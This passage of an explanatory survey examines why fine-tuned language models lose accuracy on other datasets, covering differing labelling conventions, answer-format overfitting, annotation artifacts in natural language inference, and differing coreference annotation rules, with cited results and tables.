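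How much of a drop in score is attributed to input shift and how much to convention shift depends on whether the texts or the labelling rules are changed first. Suppose that two conventions disagree on 15% of the source's texts and 25% of the target's, and that a model follows the source's rules perfectly. Changing the texts first attributes the whole 25-point drop to convention shift. Changing the rules first attributes 15 points to convention shift and 10 to input shift, because the rules disagree on more of the target's texts. A report of how much of the drop was due to convention should therefore state the order.

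A more serious complication is that the middle quantity may not exist, because the source's rules may not cover the target's texts, as with AmbiQT's rules and Ambrosia's scope questions. Cai and colleagues note that two labelling rules can be compared only on inputs that are reasonably common in both datasets. They therefore train a classifier to predict which dataset an input came from, give the most weight to the inputs it can't tell apart, and measure the change of rules on those. This adds a third part to the split, since the inputs now change twice, from the source to the shared set and from there to the target. If two text benchmarks differ in topic and style, the classifier might be right nearly every time, leaving few shared inputs to compare. The other way to get the middle quantity is to have people relabel the target's texts under the source's rules.

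### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two groups label the same 1,000 texts as acceptable or unacceptable. They agree on the clear cases, which make up most of the texts, but disagree on every borderline case because one group's rules are stricter. A base model gets 10% of the clear cases wrong and guesses on the borderline ones. A model fine-tuned on one group's labels has learned that group's rules perfectly.

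With 150 borderline texts, the base model gets 765 of the 850 clear cases and 75 of the borderline cases right under either group's labels, for an accuracy of 84%. The fine-tuned model gets every case right under the source's labels. Under the target's labels, it gets all 850 clear cases right and all 150 borderline cases wrong, for an accuracy of 85%. With 250 borderline texts, the base model gets 675 clear cases and 125 borderline cases right, or 80%, while the fine-tuned model gets only the 750 clear cases right under the target's labels, or 75%.

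| Borderline texts | Base model, either set of labels | Fine-tuned, source labels | Fine-tuned, target labels | Share of the gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 84% | 100% | 85% | 6% |
| 250 | 80% | 100% | 75% | −25% |

The last column is the improvement over the base model on the target labels divided by the improvement on the source labels. In the first row, this is 1 point divided by 16 points. In the second row, fine-tuning made the model 5 points worse on the target labels.

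In both rows, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on clear cases from 90% to 100%, which is an improvement under both sets of rules. With 150 borderline texts, the fine-tuned model gains 85 clear cases and loses the 75 borderline cases that the base model got right by chance. With 250, it gains 75 and loses 125. If b is the borderline share, the base model scores 0.9 − 0.4b on the target and the fine-tuned model scores 1 − b, so their scores are equal when b is one sixth. A fine-tuned model that scores no better than the base model overall may therefore have improved a lot on one group of texts and become much worse on another. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where a hospital's readmission model might lose only two points of accuracy at a new hospital and still seriously harm one group of patients.

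Assuming that the base model guesses can make fine-tuning look more helpful than it is. A base model may have its own default rules, and these may match the target's. If it already followed the target's rules on all 150 borderline texts, it would score 91.5% on the target benchmark, and fine-tuning on the source's labels would lower that score by 6.5 points.

### Output format, the simplest convention

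Every dataset also has a rule for the answer format, such as "True" or "False", a letter, or a list. This is the easiest convention to study because a program can check it and it doesn't change which answer is correct.

Models learn a dataset's answer format very quickly. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Google's 13-billion-parameter mT5 model on a natural language inference dataset whose only answers are "True" and "False". During training, they also tested it on trivia questions, with a worked example in each prompt. After 300 training steps, it answered 90% of the trivia questions with "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it gave one of those answers more than 99% of the time when asked to translate English into German.

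To find out when the model learned the format, the researchers randomly shuffled the labels, which kept the format but removed any connection between a label and its sentences. They then compared the parameter changes computed from the real labels with those computed from the shuffled ones. At the start of training, the two pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1. After 400 steps, the similarity was about 0.2. So at first the model was learning almost only the format. This is expected from the loss, because every example pushes the model towards the same format, while what the examples teach about meaning varies.

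Format also affects how well a model learns the rest of the task. In *Lost in Formatting*, Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro (2026) ran over 280 experiments with eight open models, six datasets and six output formats that carry the same information. For "Alice visited Paris", one format lists the names with their types and another copies out the whole sentence with a label after every word. The choice of format mattered most on BC5CDR, a set of biomedical texts with about 19 chemical and disease names each. Llama 3.1 8B got an F1 of 45.0% when fine-tuned to write a plain list of names and types, and 89.7% when fine-tuned on the same texts to label every word. Models writing lists tended to skip names, or to repeat one name until they reached the output limit.

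That case is extreme: on OntoNotes, whose texts are much shorter, the same model scored between 87.6% and 90.1% in all six formats. Larger models were generally less sensitive to the format. Ravikumar and colleagues tested each model only in the format it was trained on, so their results don't show what happens when the format changes after training. But the results are enough to show that a low score in one format is poor evidence that a model can't recognise the names.

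*On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to a test of transfer. The study used Danish comments from Facebook and Reddit labelled "offensive" or "not offensive". The researchers wrote eleven prompts for the same decision, fine-tuned four open models on each prompt separately, and tested every version on the other ten prompts. Versions trained to choose between A and B, or to fill in a blank, had F1 scores near zero on the other prompts. Versions trained on prompts about the comment's intent or its effect on the target did better, though the best training prompt varied by model.

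The comments and labels were the same throughout, so different ideas of offensiveness among annotators can't explain the failures. The scoring method explains some of them. The program counted any answer it couldn't read as "not offensive", so a model that recognised an offensive comment but wrote "A" instead of the expected "ja" (yes) got no credit. In a related experiment, the models were trained only on a plain yes-or-no prompt and then tested on all eleven prompts. On a test set with equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive comments, fine-tuning lowered the share of readable answers from 89% to 26% for Llama and from 84% to 49% for Qwen, but raised it from 75% to 90% for Gemma. Some unreadable answers were empty or endlessly repetitive, which is a breakdown rather than a learned format. The near-zero scores are good evidence that trained formats transfer badly, but weak evidence about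 whether the models could still recognise an offensive comment.

A model trained on a mixture of tasks can learn several answer formats and choose among them based on how the input looks. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) gives an example from Tülu 3, an open model whose training data include exercises in extracting facts from a passage. Those exercises use headings such as "Context:" and have short answers such as "YES" or "No". When the researchers put 1,500 logic questions into the same layout without requesting short answers, Tülu 3's responses were 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. A comparison model, Qwen2-7B, hardly changed.

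If models become dependent on an answer format because it never varies in training, then varying it should make them less dependent. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) reports that training GLM4 and Llama 3.1 models on the same questions in several answer formats made their answers more accurate and more consistent across formats. Extra multiple-choice training alone didn't account for the gains.

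### When the rules carry over

By the same argument, fine-tuning should help on other datasets whose rules mostly agree with the source's. Yang and colleagues' mixed results with Llama-2 fit this prediction, though they didn't measure how far the datasets' rules agreed. The two tasks with clear gains were paraphrase detection and natural language inference, where different annotators usually give a pair of sentences the same label. Fine-tuning hurt in summarisation, where every dataset has its own length and style. The training examples came from XSum, whose summaries are one sentence long, and one test set was CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries are several sentences long. Tripling the number of training examples didn't close the gap with the base model there.

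Part of this contrast comes from how Yang and colleagues scored the answers. On classification tasks, they took the permitted label with the highest probability as the model's answer, so answering in the wrong format couldn't lower its score. For summaries and questions, they measured word overlap with a reference text, which penalises a different length or style even when the content is right. They also removed some differences between the classification datasets. Yelp reviews have one to five stars, but the training labels were only "positive" and "negative", so they counted ratings above 3.5 as positive.

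When Yang and colleagues removed the protection against format errors, the models trained on sentiment, paraphrase or inference labels also did badly, scoring almost zero at writing summaries and questions because they mostly wrote labels. Yang and colleagues suspected that the prompts were part of the cause, since the prompts for all the tasks began with the same symbols. With prompts that began differently, the sentiment model started to produce summaries but still failed to write questions. It had learned to answer with a label whenever a prompt looked like the ones it was trained on, but it hadn't lost the ability to write summaries.

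## Cues that annotators leave in the examples

Natural language inference was one of the tasks on which Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama-2 models generalized well, probably because different annotators tend to agree on its labels. Yet much of the research on annotation artifacts concerns this task. The wording of the examples can reveal the labels even when every label is correct.

### How the instructions shape the wording

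In this task the first sentence is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. The three labels are entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction and neutral. SNLI, a Stanford dataset from 2015, has about 570,000 such pairs. Crowd workers read photo captions, which served as the premises, and wrote three hypotheses for each: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false.

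In the instructions' example, the caption was "Two dogs are running through a field" and the three sentences were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found the same features throughout the workers' sentences. Entailed sentences often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" or "outdoors". Neutral ones added a purpose or a detail. Contradictions contained "nobody" or "no", or described someone sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity in a photo. Length was also a clue, since neutral sentences tended to be long and entailed ones short. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers, who also wanted to write quickly.

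Some of these cues strongly predict the label. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that in SNLI's training set, 99.7% of the hypotheses containing "Nobody" are contradictions, as are 85% of those containing "video games". No single cue is common enough to matter much, but there are a great many of them.

### Predicting the label from the hypothesis alone

Nobody can tell whether "A man is asleep" follows from a premise without seeing the premise. If a classifier can predict the label anyway, the hypotheses must contain cues. This test is called a partial-input baseline, and Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, divide it into four steps:

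1. Choose which part of the input to keep, here the hypothesis.
2. Delete the rest from every training and test example, leaving the labels alone.
3. Train a new model on the shortened training examples.
4. Test it on the shortened test examples.

Always giving the most common label, the usual baseline, scores 34.3% on SNLI and about 35% on MultiNLI's two test sets. Gururangan and colleagues used a simple classifier that looks only at which words and pairs of adjacent words a sentence contains. From the hypotheses alone, it scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MultiNLI test sets.

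In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets with a neural network. It beat the most common label on six of them. Accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis alone | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them | 55.5 | 35.5 |
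| SPR | A program converted another dataset | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Programs generated them | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | A program swapped words | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| ADD-1, SICK, MPE, DPR | Various | 42.4 to 85.3 | Same as hypothesis alone |

The gains relative to the score for the most common label were largest where workers had written the sentences to fit a label. But the other gains show that a baseline can succeed for reasons other than the annotators' habits. SPR contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can label correctly without a premise. In FN+, the word swaps sometimes produced nonsense like "That is the way the system creations", so bad grammar was a sign that the hypothesis didn't follow.

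### Whether the full model uses the cue

Gururangan and colleagues then divided SNLI's test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabelled. They tested three models trained on both the premise and the hypothesis. The best scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

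That conclusion is too strong. A model that used only the classifier's cues would score 0% on the hard examples, because the cues give the wrong answer on all of them. The best model got nearly three quarters of them right, so it must usually have used the premise. Some of the hard examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to cues.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether models rely on these cues. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on SNLI. They picked test examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise in which she walks an ox through a green field. In the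 rewritten premise she rides the ox in the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. A model that used the hypothesis alone would give the same answer as before and be wrong every time.

RoBERTa gave the new correct label for 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples. The examples covered six kinds of label change, with 50 examples of each. Accuracy was between 76% and 90% on five of them, but only 42% on the change from neutral to entailment. This would be expected if the model had learned that a hypothesis with extra details is neutral, and sometimes labeled it neutral even when the new premise supplied those details. So RoBERTa mostly used the premise, but the cues still seem to have affected some of its answers.

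Better base models seem to depend less on cues. Liu and colleagues built a harsher test from examples in which every strong cue points to the wrong label. Among models trained on SNLI, InferSent, which predates BERT, scored 97.2% when the cues pointed to the right label and 58.9% when they pointed to the wrong one. RoBERTa scored 98.9% and 75.8%. RoBERTa is small and old by current standards, so the size of the effect may be quite different in the models people fine-tune today.

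### When a partial-input baseline fails

A low score from a partial-input baseline doesn't show that a dataset is free of artifacts. Feng and colleagues showed this with an artificial version of SNLI that has a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Code word A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. The researchers arranged the other combinations so that each code word occurs equally often with all three labels. A model that sees both sentences can therefore get every answer right from the code words without understanding either sentence, even though a model that sees only one can do no better than chance.

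Real data contain weaker cues of this kind. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on SNLI's hypotheses alone, and it reached 70.1% accuracy. When they added just the last noun of each premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, so adding one apparently useless word corrected 15% of the first classifier's errors. For example, the noun "camera" helped the classifier label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, because children who face a camera in the training captions are usually smiling.

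A low score from a model that sees only the hypothesis is evidence that a dataset is robust against simple artifacts only if the model was first trained on that dataset's hypotheses, because a model can't exploit annotators' habits it hasn't seen. People still draw this conclusion from low scores alone. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two models with 27 billion parameters had an F1 of only 21% to 29% when they saw the hypothesis alone, and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. But a model can easily score below chance without training on the dataset. If it sensibly answered "neutral" whenever the premise was missing, it would have a macro-F1 of about 17% on a balanced dataset.

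### Patterns that belong to one annotator

Some cues are specific to individual annotators. In many datasets a few workers write most of the examples, and a random split puts each worker's examples in both the training set and the test set. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tests for effects of this overlap in MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA (science facts) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

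In one study, putting an identifier for the annotator in front of each example raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4% and on MultiNLI from 82.9% to 84.5%, so knowing who wrote an example helps to predict its answer. The study also fine-tuned BERT to recognise annotators from the writing alone. Its F1 was between 76% and 91% for each of the five most productive annotators of CommonsenseQA, but below 50% for MultiNLI's annotators.

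Finally, they tested BERT on examples from annotators whose work it hadn't been trained on. For each dataset, they chose five groups of five less productive annotators, removed each group's examples from training and compared accuracy on those examples with accuracy on a random test set of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups, though each group had only about 40 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are imprecise. On the other datasets, accuracy ranged from 10 points lower to 7 points higher for CommonsenseQA and from 5 lower to 3 higher for MultiNLI.

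Geva and colleagues tested whether models did worse on unseen annotators only because those annotators wrote harder questions. They held out each of the most productive annotators in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set, keeping its size the same. Accuracy on the person's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It wouldn't have risen so much if the questions were inherently hard, though an annotator's questions may share topics as well as style. Accuracy changed little on MultiNLI, which has far more examples and annotators.

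For OpenBookQA at least, part of a model's in-domain score therefore depends on training on examples by the same annotators who wrote the test questions. A second benchmark usually has different annotators, so the model is likely to lose that advantage.

### Five tests of common sense

Do cues explain why models fail on other benchmarks? Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, fine-tuned a RoBERTa system on each of five multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and tested each version on all five. The benchmarks ask for the likeliest explanation of two events (aNLI), what happens next (HellaSwag), how to do a physical task (PIQA), how people will act or feel (Social IQA), and general facts and simple logic (CycIC). Accuracy in per cent:

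| Trained on | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQA | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 81.9 | 61.1 | 70.2 | 53.1 | 44.2 |
| HellaSwag | 68.1 | 83.5 | 69.9 | 51.5 | 35.1 |
| PIQA | 68.0 | 56.4 | 75.6 | 51.0 | 37.1 |
| Social IQA | 68.8 | 60.4 | 68.7 | 76.9 | 50.8 |
| CycIC | 62.8 | 49.0 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 81.1 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 | 33 | 20 |

Every version scored highest on its own benchmark, and on each benchmark the version trained on it beat those trained on others. Kejriwal and Shen measured each drop as a share of the in-domain accuracy. By that measure PIQA looks robust, with losses of 7% to 17%, compared with 37% to 57% for CycIC. Much of this contrast comes from the number of answer choices, which determines how accurate guessing is. The version trained on CycIC keeps half of the in-domain margin over guessing when tested on PIQA (12.8 of 25.6 points), and the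 version trained on Social IQA keeps about half when tested on CycIC (30.8 of 61.1), yet the reported losses are 17% and 37%.

Kejriwal and Shen think dataset bias is the most plausible explanation, but they inferred this by ruling out some alternatives and didn't test it. They suggested deleting the questions to see whether the answer choices alone reveal the correct answer, and left that for later work. A simpler explanation is that the benchmarks test different knowledge, since knowing how to clean a shower door doesn't help much in predicting how a friend will feel. The table also has no score for the system before fine-tuning, so it can't show whether training on one benchmark helped or hurt on the others.

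### Cues in text written by language models

Developers now often have a language model write examples, as Preply did for rare grammar mistakes. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. They then trained BERT classifiers on the hypotheses alone and tested each one on all four datasets. Accuracy in per cent:

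| Hypotheses used for training | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (people) | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

The models' sentences revealed the label far more often than the workers' did. GPT-4 was especially repetitive and used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. In a longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a simple classifier using only ten words correctly labelled over 60% of each model's hypotheses. Labelling errors don't explain this. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset, they agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of SNLI's.

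The classifier trained on sentences written by people scored 88% on sentences written by GPT-4 and 72% on other sentences written by people. It had never seen a premise, so it can't have learned inference, but its score on the GPT-4 sentences would look like excellent transfer. A model can therefore do well out of domain because two benchmarks share cues. This risk is greatest when the benchmarks' makers used the same instructions or the same language model.

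### What happens when researchers remove the cues

There is only weak evidence that removing cues raises accuracy on other datasets, as it should if cues cause the failures there. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, trained an inference model on SNLI together with a second classifier, which was trained to predict the label from the model's internal representation of the hypothesis. Training also adjusts the representation to make the second classifier fail, which should remove the cues. On a toy dataset in which an extra letter gave away the label, the method raised accuracy on clean examples from 50% to 100%.

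On real data, the method beat ordinary training on 9 of 12 test sets. Eight of those gains were under 2 points, even though Belinkov and colleagues had tuned the method separately for each target dataset, using examples from that dataset. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points on SNLI's hard examples, where removing cues should have helped most.

A second method, which paired hypotheses with random premises during training, had larger effects, including gains of 31 points on SICK and 13 on SPR. However, the resulting accuracies of 56.8% and 65.4% are almost exactly what Poliak and colleagues report for always giving the most common label. The same is roughly true of the method's other two largest gains. These models may have learned little more than to favour one label.

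*Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) keeps all the training examples but weights them differently. Each example's weight is 1 / P(y|h), where P(y|h) is the probability of its label y given only the hypothesis h. Suppose 95 of 100 hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions and 5 are neutral. Each contradiction gets a weight of 1/0.95 and each neutral example a weight of 1/0.05, so both groups have a total weight of 100 and the word no longer predicts the label. In practice, Zhang and colleagues softened the weights, because a small error in a low probability changes the weight greatly.

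With one such setting, a model trained on MultiNLI improved from 41.2% to 48.8% on JOCI and from 56.7% to 58.4% on SICK, but fell from 68.5% to 64.2% on SNLI and from 76.2% to 71.5% on MultiNLI itself. Much of this pattern arises because removing a cue helps when the test dataset lacks or reverses it, and hurts when the two datasets share it. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI did worse than chance on JOCI, where MultiNLI's cues are misleading, and much better than chance on SNLI, whose workers had similar instructions and habits.

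Deleting the suspicious examples can lower overall accuracy. Liu and colleagues removed every SNLI training example that contained a strong cue, which left about two thirds of the data. A model called ESIM then improved from 68.2% to 70.9% on examples with misleading cues, but its overall accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.2%. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deletion can also create new artifacts. For example, removing all the contradictions that contain "no" makes the word a sign that the label is not contradiction.

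Another approach is to change how people write the examples. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, compared the usual instructions with four alternatives, collecting 8,500 examples with each. In one alternative, annotators edited a copy of the premise instead of writing a new sentence, which largely removed the association between negation and contradiction. All four alternatives reduced the cues, but none produced better training data for a set of eight other language tasks. Those tasks aren't inference datasets with different cues, so the result is weak evidence about the failures discussed here.

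### Cues and conventions

None of these methods can fix a difference in annotation conventions, because they don't change the rule behind the labels. In SNLI's example, "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts "Two dogs are running through a field" only if both sentences describe the same animals at the same moment. Annotators who treated the sentences as separate statements would call the pair neutral. Zhang and colleagues' weights could make the word "couch" useless as a cue, but the pair would still be labeled "contradiction", and the model would still learn SNLI's rule from it.

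JOCI shows how this can affect a score. Its annotators rated how likely each hypothesis was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). To compare it with other datasets, Poliak and colleagues converted 1 to contradiction, 5 to entailment and everything between to neutral, and Zhang and colleagues did the same. But SNLI's workers wrote entailed sentences to be *definitely* true, so a hypothesis that is very likely but not certain should be labeled neutral under SNLI's rule and entailment under the converted JOCI labels. Zhang and colleagues' reweighted model still got 51% of JOCI wrong, and some of those errors may come from this mismatch.

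Sometimes the annotation convention creates the cue. Several recent benchmarks label the step at which an AI agent's failed run went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, replaying the run can confirm a decisive step for only 11.1% of the failures. For the rest, the choice of step is a convention. If a benchmark contains few failures with a real decisive step, its labels nearly always point to the moment when the agent gave up. Picking the last step every time then gives the right answer in nearly every case, even though this ignores the content of the run. On the confirmed failures alone, the best rule based on position dropped to near chance.

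If the labels in a training set favor the last step, nobody can remove that cue without changing the labels. In ProcessBench, a set of worked solutions, the label marks the first wrong step, which is usually early. A model fine-tuned to pick the last step would do badly there, both because of the cue it learned and because the labeling convention differs.

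## Different rules for marking names and references in text

When labelling rules are written down, researchers should be able to predict which answers a model trained on one dataset will get wrong on another that follows different rules. They can check such predictions for coreference resolution and named entity recognition, because most makers of datasets for these tasks have described their rules in detail.

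Coreference resolution is the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. In "Robert woke up before he went to school", "Robert" and "he" form one group. A mention is an expression that an annotator or a model marks.

### One sentence, three annotations

*ezCoref* (Gupta, Karpinska and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a news item that jokingly proposes a CIA version of the Miranda warning, the notice that US police read to suspects. It would tell plotters that they have "the right to conceal your coup intentions, because we may rat on you". Annotators differed on whether to mark "your" and "you" and link them as references to the same people. The annotators of OntoNotes left both unmarked, because the words address nobody in particular. The annotators of ARRAU, a dataset of news and conversations, marked each one but treated it as referring to nothing, and so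 linked none of them. Crowd workers hired by Gupta and colleagues put every "you" and "your" in one group and every "we" in another.

The workers were taught only the cases that seven existing datasets treat alike, such as personal pronouns, and used their own judgement for the rest. Five workers annotated each of 240 passages from those datasets, and their combined answers agreed more than 90% with the experts' on several of the datasets. That figure is inflated by expressions that refer to something mentioned only once, which are easy to agree on. Without them, agreement among the workers ranged from 60% on quiz questions to 73% on fiction.

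The workers' intuitions also differed from most written guidelines, which treat appositives such as "Abe, the chef" the same way as sentences like "He is the teacher". Workers almost always linked the two halves of the appositives, but a majority linked the two halves of the sentences in only about 35% of cases.

### Scores follow the rules

Porada, Olteanu and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models*, compared the rules of three large datasets with the scores of models trained on them. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, a doctoral thesis, presents the same results as part of a longer argument. Experts annotated OntoNotes, university students annotated the English exam passages in PreCo, and players of an online game annotated most of Phrase Detectives. PreCo's guidelines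 aren't public, so the researchers worked out its rules from the published description and the data. Some of the differences:

| Expression | OntoNotes | PreCo | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| General nouns, such as "dogs" in "dogs can bark" | Only if linked to a pronoun or a definite phrase, or in a headline | Yes | Yes |
| Verbs, such as "grow" linked to "the growth" | Yes | No | No |
| "Abe, the chef" | Recorded separately, not as coreference | Yes | Recorded separately |
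| "He is the teacher" | No | Yes | Recorded separately |
| Modifiers, such as "Taiwan" in "Taiwan authorities" | Most proper nouns only | Yes | No stated restriction |

In one PreCo passage about melting permafrost, for example, the annotators linked two mentions of "trees". A model trained on OntoNotes didn't link them, which would usually be correct under OntoNotes' rules.

The researchers fine-tuned the LingMess model separately on each dataset and scored it with B³. For each mention the model marks, B³ precision is the share of the group the model put it in that belongs with that mention. Recall is the share of a mention's true group that the model found. Both are averaged over all mentions.

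One extra link can lower a model's score a lot. In the text "Robert laughed. He is the teacher.", the only group under OntoNotes' rules is "Robert" and "He". A model that has learned PreCo's rules adds "the teacher". Two of the group's three members are then right for "Robert" and for "He", and none are right for "the teacher", so precision is (2/3 + 2/3 + 0) / 3, or 44%. Recall is still 100%, so F1 is 62%, while the same answer would score 100% on PreCo.

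The F1 scores for LingMess, in per cent:

| Mentions scored | Trained and tested on OntoNotes | Trained on PreCo, tested on OntoNotes | Trained and tested on PreCo | Trained on OntoNotes, tested on PreCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.5 | 52.9 | 76.3 | 64.2 |
| General nouns | 54.1 | 14.0 | 70.5 | 12.0 |
| Modifiers | 81.0 | 23.9 | 77.1 | 5.0 |
| As in "He is the teacher" | 50.0 | 0.8 | 63.7 | 0.8 |

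On the OntoNotes test set, the model trained on PreCo scored 27 points lower than the one trained on OntoNotes. The gap was 40 points for general nouns and 57 for modifiers. In PreCo, the three types make up as much as 27% of mentions, and the model trained on OntoNotes got almost none of them right.

Despite these low scores, the model trained on PreCo recognised many of the links that OntoNotes' annotators had marked. Its recall for general nouns on OntoNotes was 52.9%, slightly above the 47.0% of the model trained on OntoNotes itself. But its precision was 8.1%, compared with 63.8%, because it also linked many general nouns that OntoNotes' rules exclude. It also marked 1,158 mentions in sentences like "He is the teacher", where OntoNotes' annotators had marked 12.

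Porada and colleagues warn that they found only correlations between scores and rules. The datasets also contain different kinds of text, and general nouns might be harder to link in unfamiliar writing. Their results on ARRAU are better evidence that the rules matter, because much of ARRAU is news, like OntoNotes, while its rules for general nouns are closer to PreCo's. If unfamiliar text were the main problem, the model trained on OntoNotes should have done better on ARRAU's general nouns, but it scored 7.3%, while the model trained on PreCo scored 48.4%. Over all of ARRAU's mentions, however, the model trained on OntoNotes scored higher, 57.8% to 51.2%.

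### What a score on another dataset measures

Porada draws on measurement theory from the social sciences, which separates what a researcher wants to measure from the procedure used to measure it. Here, researchers use test scores to measure how well a model resolves coreference. But coreference has several competing definitions, so a model's score on a second dataset depends both on its ability and on how far the two datasets' definitions differ. A single average can't separate the two. Reporting scores by type at least shows whether the losses fall where the rules disagree. This is less exact than splitting the drop into input shift and convention shift, but it doesn't require relabeling the texts.

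Porada thinks different marking rules can make the ranking of models unreliable, as well as their exact scores. When both models were trained on OntoNotes, the much larger LinkAppend beat LingMess on four of five other datasets. On the fifth, LitBank, LingMess won by 65.5% to 64.3%. LitBank consists of literary texts in which annotators marked only pronouns and six kinds of thing, including people, places and vehicles. LingMess tends to mark fewer mentions than LinkAppend, which usually lowers its score but may have helped it on LitBank. The difference is only 1.2 points and LitBank's test set has only ten documents, so this example is weak evidence that marking rules changed the ranking.

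Porada and colleagues see two problems with trying to avoid the disagreement by testing only on the types that all datasets treat alike. It isn't always clear whether a dataset includes a given type, and someone would still have to say what the remaining types are supposed to measure.

### The same guidelines, applied differently

Differences in written rules don't fully explain why scores fall across datasets, because a model can also do much worse on a dataset that follows the same guidelines as its training data. OntoGUM was made by using a program to convert GUM, a corpus of many kinds of English text annotated by linguistics students, to OntoNotes' rules. LingMess trained on OntoNotes scored 79.5% on OntoNotes but 65.7% on OntoGUM. That drop of 14 points is nearly as large as its drop on PreCo, whose rules are different, though PreCo's simple exam passages may be easier for the model.

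The fall was steepest for nested mentions, where one mention lies inside another that refers to the same thing. LingMess's F1 for them fell from 55.6% to zero, and LinkAppend's from 54.1% to 3.8%. In "the bed itself", for example, LinkAppend linked "itself" to the whole phrase. Porada counts this link as correct, but OntoGUM doesn't include it. OntoGUM's developers had deliberately removed such links when converting the annotations. Porada suggests that the two groups had interpreted the same guidelines differently.

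This is weak evidence on its own, because OntoGUM's test set has only two annotated nested mentions and the explanation is a conjecture from reading examples. Scores for more common types also fell, from 54.1% to 20.4% for general nouns and from 81.0% to 47.5% for modifiers. Differences in how the rules were applied could have caused these drops, but so could GUM's wider range of texts.

A dataset's training labels can also differ from its test labels. On the Phrase Detectives test set, LingMess scored only 36.8% when trained on Phrase Detectives, but 69.8% when trained on OntoNotes. Players of the Phrase Detectives game labelled the training set, whereas experts labelled the test set. Gupta and colleagues had found many missing links in an earlier version of the dataset. In one fairy tale, for example, the annotations split the mentions of a single suitor into separate groups. A model trained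 on such labels would learn to leave out links that the experts made, which fits the low recall (28.0%) of the Phrase Detectives-trained model on OntoNotes.

### Training on several sets of rules

In an earlier study, *On Generalization in Coreference Resolution*, Toshniwal, Xia and colleagues (2021) tried to overcome the differences by training on OntoNotes, LitBank and PreCo together. They kept five other datasets for testing only, and didn't tell the model which dataset a text came from.

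They first had to deal with singletons, which are mentions of something that the text refers to only once. Annotators marked no singletons in OntoNotes, but singletons make up 52% of PreCo's mentions. Toshniwal and colleagues therefore trained a program to find mentions in OntoNotes and added its 30,000 most confident extra guesses to the training data as singletons. They also limited how many OntoNotes and PreCo documents the model saw in each round of training, because PreCo has 36,120 training documents and LitBank has 80. Scores in per cent, with the last column averaged from their results:

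| Trained on | OntoNotes | LitBank | PreCo | Five unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 79.6 | 54.6 | 44.0 | 60.9 |
| LitBank | 56.6 | 77.2 | 46.8 | 53.9 |
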